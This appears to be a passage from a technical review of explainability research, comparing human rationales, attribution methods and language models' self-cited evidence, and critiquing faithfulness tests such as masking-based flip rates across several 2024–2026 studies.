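Most of the changes from training on human rationales are tiny. The clearest improvement is for BERT on arguments about new topics, where F1 rose from 0.69 to about 0.79, nearly matching its score on familiar topics. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens note that argument classifiers tend to rely on topic-specific vocabulary, which is useless on a new topic. The human rationales seem to have made BERT rely less on that vocabulary, but the same training made the other three models slightly worse on average.

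ModernBERT's 22% gain on HateXplain started from a low baseline. Its F1 rose from 0.50 to about 0.61, still below the 0.66 that BERT achieved without rationales. The extra training signal may have made up for poor training rather than corrected a reliance on the wrong tokens. Among the earlier studies that Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens reviewed, some found better accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data, while others found little or no benefit.

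The researchers had expected sufficiency to predict where training on human rationales would help, because a rationale with a good sufficiency score should be informative, and a model should learn more from informative rationales. Across six datasets, the correlation for BERT had the expected sign, at −0.49, but was far from statistically significant, and the other models showed weak correlations or none. Six data points are too few to rule out a relationship, but these results give no reason to choose training data by sufficiency. Sufficiency was also unrelated to how well a model could learn to identify the marked words. Training on the human rationales did not make them more sufficient for BERT or Pythia, the two models checked.

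Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens argue that sufficiency measures the influence of the text around the rationale, and suggest calling it "contextual impact". In one SST example, the rationale is "the greatest family-oriented". The model was more confident that the review was positive when given only these words, because the rest of the sentence pushed the prediction toward negative. A sufficiency score near zero may mean that the rationale is strong and the context irrelevant, or that influences within the context cancel out. The score can't distinguish these cases because it measures only the net effect of deleting the context.

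Their second line of evidence is weaker. They found that the texts with the highest scores, where the context contributed most, were usually the ones the model classified correctly. However, they computed the score for the correct label $y$ instead of the predicted one:

$$p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid r)$$

If this exceeds 0.5, then $p(y \mid x)$ must also exceed 0.5, so in a task with two labels the model's prediction has to be correct. If it is below −0.5, the prediction has to be wrong. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens observed exactly these two thresholds for BERT on arguments about new topics. At least part of the pattern therefore follows from the formula and is not evidence of how models use context.

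In HateXplain, union rationales had lower sufficiency scores than intersection rationales for all four models, partly because union rationales contain more words. Training on union rationales also helped at least as much as training on intersection rationales. This training result suggests that words marked by only one or two annotators are often useful evidence, and that a strict majority vote may discard some of it.

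### Three readings of low overlap

A low overlap score does not by itself show that a model is right for the wrong reasons, though people often conclude this. Overlap could just as well be low because annotators left an insult unmarked or marked whole sentences. Models are sometimes right for the wrong reasons, as the film ratings in IMDB show, and BERT's improvement on new argument topics suggests that it had been relying on topic words. In both cases, the evidence comes from changing the input or the training.

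The human annotations may also be incomplete. This is well supported for the film reviews, where exhaustive annotators marked more than twice as large a share of the text as the original annotators did. If incompleteness explains a low score, overlap should rise as more annotators contribute. The rise must exceed what a random selection would gain, since that also overlaps more with a larger human rationale. But incompleteness can't explain all of the mismatch, because even with more marking, people would not select the planted tokens or the full stops that an attribution method picks from a non-causal text.

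The overlap score alone does not measure faithfulness. The planted shortcuts make this hard to dispute, since a faithful explanation would have zero overlap with the human rationales in those cases. But human rationales can still help to explain a model if you treat them as a guess about what it uses and test that guess by running the model. This test needs no attribution method, so biases like the one towards the start of the text can't affect it, although the model may still behave erratically on fragments.

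In the example of the man on the couch, the model's prediction changed when the input contained only "sits" and "laying", so the next step is to restore other words. If restoring "man" in both sentences brings the prediction back, the annotator probably left out something necessary. If the prediction returns only with "cushion" and "pencil", the model probably depends on words that no reader would accept as evidence of a contradiction.

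## Input passages that language models cite as their own evidence

A simpler way to get a rationale is to ask a language model that follows instructions to quote the input words behind its answer. People can read such a citation without knowing about gradients or probabilities, so they may be tempted to treat it as an explanation of how the model reached its prediction.

### A citation is a second output

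An attribution method computes its scores from the prediction, using gradients, attention weights or reruns on altered text. A citation $c$ comes from a further step, in which the model receives the text $x$, its answer $\hat y$ and a request $q$, and generates a likely continuation:

$$\hat y \sim p(\cdot \mid x), \qquad c \sim p(\cdot \mid x, \hat y, q)$$

The $c$ produced in the second step need not contain the words that affected the first. The model learned from human text, where people justify a verdict by quoting opinions or facts, so it is likely to write a justification that a person might have written. It may also have seen the human annotations during training, a possibility that Brandl and Eberle (2024) could not rule out for their models in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*. Citations can therefore agree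 well with human rationales whether or not they are faithful.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that language models have no access to the process behind their outputs, which makes real introspection unlikely. A model can still cite the words its prediction depended on, since the same network processes the same text when predicting and when citing, but this has to be tested.

### Prompted words against attention and gradients

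Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, measured both the faithfulness of rationales and their overlap with human annotations. They used 300 test pairs from e-SNLI and about 100 biographies from MedicalBios, for which the model has to name the person's medical occupation. They prompted five models to cite evidence from the input and, for the three open models, also computed attention weights, gradients and gradient times input. In the fairest comparison, each method had to return as many words as people had marked in that text.

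To measure agreement with human annotations, the researchers gave each model the correct label and asked which words supported it. The table shows token F1 in percent for the best of three attribution methods and the best of two prompts.

| Model | e-SNLI: attribution | e-SNLI: citation | MedicalBios: attribution | MedicalBios: citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 46.1 | 47.0 | 41.0 | 48.4 |
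| Llama-2-7B | 48.7 | 50.9 | 41.5 | 52.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.8 | 44.7 | 39.5 | 58.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 44.3 | – | 57.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 55.8 | – | 59.3 |
| Random words | 27 | 27 | 22 | 22 |

Citations were 7 to 19 points ahead on MedicalBios, but on e-SNLI the two were nearly level.

Llama-2's result on e-SNLI shows that agreement with human rationales reveals little about a model's prediction. The open models were right about a third of the time, no better than guessing among three labels. When the researchers masked every word of both sentences, Llama-2 changed its answer for only 0.3% of the pairs. Its answers barely depended on the text, yet its citations for the correct labels matched human rationales better than those of any other model except GPT-4 Turbo.

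To test faithfulness, Fayyaz and colleagues asked each model for the words that supported its own prediction, masked them, and counted how often the prediction changed. This flip rate is a yes-or-no version of comprehensiveness. It can't be used to compare methods on a model that ignores its input, so they first fine-tuned the three open models on each task. The table gives the flip rates on e-SNLI after fine-tuning, in percent.

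| Words masked | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attribution method | 52.7 | 61.0 | 56.0 |
| Best citation prompt | 40.3 | 55.0 | 50.7 |
| Human rationale | 49.7 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Random words | 32.7 | 45.0 | 36.7 |
| Everything | 66.3 | 63.0 | 77.3 |

Attribution was more faithful than the models' citations, because it found words that mattered more to the prediction. The citations had agreed with people about equally well or slightly better. The size of the gap in faithfulness is uncertain. The researchers capped the number of masked words, but a citation could fall short of the cap or include words that weren't in the text. The number of masked words strongly affects the flip rate, which rose from 37% to 64% for Mistral with one prompt when there was no cap. Part of the citations' deficit may therefore come from masking fewer words.

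On MedicalBios, the flip rates for the best attribution method and the best prompt differed by less than two points (about two biographies) for each fine-tuned model. All the flip rates were low. Masking the human rationale changed 21% to 25% of predictions, while masking the whole biography changed 74% to 84%, so the words outside the rationale usually supported the same answer.

Human rationales had higher flip rates than both citation prompts for all three models on both tasks, and higher flip rates than every attribution method in four of these six cases. For these models, the annotators' marks were therefore a better guide to what the prediction depended on than the model's own citations. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to use the same cues as people. It also brought attribution closer to the human marks. On e-SNLI, the token F1 of Llama-2's gradients rose from 37.3 to 45.6, while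 the two citation prompts changed by −0.4 and +2.1 points. Gradients thus improved in both faithfulness and agreement with human marks once the model had started to use the text. Citations had less to gain in agreement because they already resembled the human marks before fine-tuning.

Models can also be trained to cite particular words. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes models on one-word explanations built from the word that an attribution method ranks highest. The quality of the resulting citations depends on the attribution method, and the paper describes its training targets as more faithful than the models' original explanations, but not as fully faithful.

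### When the test chooses the order

Brandl and Eberle reached the opposite conclusion about faithfulness. They asked four open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters and no fine-tuning on the tasks, to cite evidence from three kinds of text. The models' citations agreed moderately with human annotations on English film-review snippets, with a Cohen's kappa of mostly 0.4 to 0.6. Kappa ranged from 0.12 to 0.48 on news articles about forced labor, which averaged 945 tokens, and from 0.12 to 0.24 on claims about climate change. The climate result looks less poor given that the annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.36.

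For the snippets and the news articles, they also masked tokens step by step and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell relative to the alternative. Early on, it fell fastest when they masked the tokens the model cited, faster than with tokens picked by gradient times input or by layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backward through the network to the input.

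But the citations had an advantage. A citation is an unordered set, so Brandl and Eberle had to choose the order in which to mask its tokens. At each step they masked the tokens whose removal lowered the score most, whereas for the attribution methods they followed each method's own ranking. A long citation with a few influential words and a lot of padding would do well, because this procedure masks the influential words first. When the researchers masked the cited tokens in random order, the effect was weaker and the early dip was no longer pronounced.

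The comparison between citations and human rationales is fairer because both received this ordering. Overall, citations were at least as faithful as human rationales, unlike in the results of Fayyaz and colleagues. The two studies used different tasks and models. This test also still favors longer selections because they contain more candidates for the first few places, while Fayyaz and colleagues limited the number of words.

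The studies also differed in which text the attribution methods could select. Fayyaz and colleagues counted only words from the input sentences. Brandl and Eberle scored the whole prompt, and the highest scores often went to structural tokens, such as the marker that opens the text. A model may need that marker to work normally, so its high score isn't necessarily wrong, but the score can't show which words in a news article are evidence.

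*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) advises comparing attribution methods only when the test removes tokens the same way for each. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) holds the amount of retained information constant. Without these controls, one method can beat another simply because the test removed more text.

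### Changing only the language of the explanation

In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) translated e-SNLI, FEVER and HateXplain into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali, and gave them to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model had to output a label, evidence copied from the input, and a short explanation. For the same text and task, the prompt requested the explanation either in the language of the text or in English. The evidence always stayed in the language of the text.

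In this study, comprehensiveness is the share of predictions that change when the cited evidence is masked, and sufficiency is the share that stay the same when everything else is masked. Higher is better for both. The table shows three of the comparisons for Qwen.

| Text | Language of explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Token F1 with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, Hindi | Hindi | 0.719 | 0.253 | 0.417 |
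| e-SNLI, Hindi | English | 0.461 | 0.387 | 0.467 |
| FEVER, Hindi | Hindi | 0.579 | 0.334 | 0.197 |
| FEVER, Hindi | English | 0.101 | 0.612 | 0.243 |
| HateXplain, Bengali | Bengali | 0.668 | 0.274 | 0.359 |
| HateXplain, Bengali | English | 0.613 | 0.332 | 0.280 |

Asking for rationales in English lowered comprehensiveness and raised sufficiency in all 24 combinations of task, language and model, while accuracy hardly changed. Agreement with human annotations nevertheless rose in 16 of the 24 and fell in the other eight. Four of those eight were on HateXplain, where Banerjee and colleagues suggest that slang and cultural cues get lost. In one Chinese example, the model cited a slur when explaining itself in Chinese but not in English.

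They interpret lower comprehensiveness combined with higher sufficiency as a sign of after-the-fact justification, meaning that the cited words could support the answer alone, but the model could reach it without them. One of their examples is a Hindi text about a woman who took an umbrella because it was raining. With a Hindi explanation, the model cited both the rain and the umbrella, and masking them changed the label. With an English explanation, it cited only the rain, and masking that didn't change the label.

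Much of the pattern may arise because asking for English makes the model less likely to change its label when words are masked, regardless of which words they are. Comprehensiveness would then fall and sufficiency would rise by about the same amount, even if the citations were no better or worse. For Llama, the fall and the rise differ by less than 0.04 in 10 of 12 cases, as this explanation predicts. It fits Qwen on FEVER less well, where comprehensiveness fell much more than sufficiency rose. Masking equally many random words under each instruction would distinguish this effect from a change in the quality of the citations, but the main results don't include this baseline. Shorter citations can't account for the pattern, since they would tend to lower sufficiency too.

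The agreement scores for e-SNLI are also rough. Banerjee and colleagues translated the annotators' free-text explanations rather than using the highlighted words. They counted only the parts that matched the input exactly, so a paraphrase counted as a miss.

### Whole sentences from classroom transcripts

In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) looked for influential sentences instead of words. The models rated teachers' feedback to students from 1 to 7 in 15-minute segments of mathematics lessons. The researchers fine-tuned eight BERT-type models and ranked the sentences with SHAP, which estimates each sentence's average effect on the output when it is added to different combinations of the others. Nine larger language models, without fine-tuning, rated the segments and listed the numbers of the ten most influential sentences. Both rankings covered 1,230 test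 segments.

SHAP and the language models rarely chose the same sentences. The average intersection-over-union of their top ten sentences was 0.085, which means they shared between one and two. Two random selections of ten from a 100-sentence segment would share one on average.

The researchers then deleted the ten sentences one at a time and averaged the changes in the rating. If $f$ is the rating and $x_{-i}$ is the text without the first $i$ sentences, the sum collapses to its end points:

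$$\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\bigl(f(x_{-(i-1)}) - f(x_{-i})\bigr) = \frac{f(x) - f(x_{-10})}{10}$$

The largest averages were 0.039 for Qwen3-235B with its own citations and 0.033 for BERT-large with SHAP, so deleting all ten sentences lowered the rating by less than 0.4 points on average. Random sentences of similar length gave −0.004 and 0.008, which suggests that both rankings included sentences that affected the rating. But because the measure keeps the sign, a sentence that lowers the rating can cancel out one that raises it, and a faithful ranking with both kinds can score close to zero.

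Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is more faithful, but this test barely supports that. Averaged over models, the change per deletion was 0.018 for SHAP and 0.017 for citations. The two rankings also explained different models. The fine-tuned models were no more accurate than a constant guess. The most accurate of them gave ratings with a standard deviation of only 0.16, so SHAP had little variation to explain.

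Their stronger evidence comes from exchanging the rankings. Deleting the sentences that language models had cited moved the fine-tuned models' ratings much less than deleting SHAP's choices, which is unsurprising because those citations were about a different model's rating. In the more informative reverse test, the first deletion of a sentence that SHAP had chosen for a fine-tuned model often shifted a language model's rating sharply. If sentences chosen for another model move the rating more than the ones the language model itself cites, its citations have missed sentences that affect its rating.

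SHAP may also have had an easier task. The fine-tuned models encode each sentence separately, then take a weighted average and apply a linear formula, so deleting one sentence leaves the encodings of the others intact. A language model processes the transcript as connected dialogue, so removing a teacher's question can change the meaning of the student's answer. Nobody had marked sentences in these transcripts as evidence for the ratings, so we can't tell from this study whether more faithful rationales were also more plausible.

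Comparing explanations of different models is risky even when the models are equally accurate. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from five language models and scored LIME and SHAP explanations on eight datasets. The faithfulness scores, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, often fluctuated while accuracy stayed stable. The researchers didn't test citations, but their results are a reason to compare citations and attribution on the same model. Their human annotations cover only 23 texts per dataset, too few to show much about whether plausibility changed along with faithfulness.

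### Do varying outputs invalidate removal tests?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests, including those of DeYoung and Fayyaz, don't suit models that explain their own answers. One reason they give is that both answers and explanations vary between runs, so a single run isn't definitive evidence. When testing cited passages, it helps to treat variation in the answers separately from variation in the citations.

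Answers vary because software usually samples them from the model's probabilities. If $p_y$ is the probability of label $y$, two runs on the same text disagree with probability

$$1 - \sum_y p_y^2$$

If a model gives two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, two answers sampled independently for the same text will differ 18% of the time. A flip rate of 18% after masking words would then be no evidence that those words mattered. Anyone who counts flips between single sampled answers can measure this baseline by running the unchanged text twice, then compare the two rates.

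Researchers can avoid randomness from sampling by using the model's probabilities or turning sampling off. DeYoung and colleagues define sufficiency and comprehensiveness using probabilities, which are computed before any sampling. Brandl and Eberle likewise measured the probabilities of the answer tokens. Fayyaz and colleagues turned sampling off, as did Bueno and colleagues. The problem is therefore most serious when a commercial service returns only text and gives no control over sampling.

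With sampling on, a language model can cite different passages for the same input. Each citation is a fixed set of words once produced, so a removal test can measure how much the prediction depends on it. If ten runs yield ten different citations, each is a separate rationale with its own score. The average score shows how faithful the model's citations usually are, and the spread shows how far a reader can trust any one of them. Turning sampling off makes an experiment repeatable but tests only one of the citations that users might see. Variation alone doesn't prove that any citation is unfaithful, because two different citations can both be sufficient, as when a comment contains two insults.

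Banerjee and colleagues used five versions of each prompt to test the related objection that results depend on wording. For Qwen on the Hindi e-SNLI pairs, comprehensiveness had a standard deviation of about 0.03 across these versions, while switching the explanation to English lowered it by 0.258. Prompt wording can't plausibly explain a gap that large. But for Llama on HateXplain, comprehensiveness fell by only 0.014 to 0.022 in three of the four languages, which could be noise if wording matters about as much there.

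Masking any words can change a model's prediction, so the raw flip rate can make cited words look far more faithful than they are unless it is compared with the rate for random words. In the e-SNLI results of Fayyaz and colleagues, masking random words flipped 33% to 45% of the fine-tuned models' predictions. Masking the words Mistral cited under its better prompt flipped 40%, about 8 points more than masking random words, while the best attribution method was 20 points above random.

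Asking a model for evidence can also change the answer that the evidence is supposed to explain. Researchers can avoid this by first getting the answer with a prompt that doesn't mention an explanation, then using the same prompt for the masked text. When a product always requests an answer and evidence together, as in the experiment on explanation languages, the test should use the combined prompt because it produces the prediction users receive.

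Masking the entire input shows when a model answers without using the text, as it did for Llama-2. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that an unchanged prediction can be evidence that an explanation is unfaithful. In that case the removal test has worked, even though it can't rank one cited passage above another.
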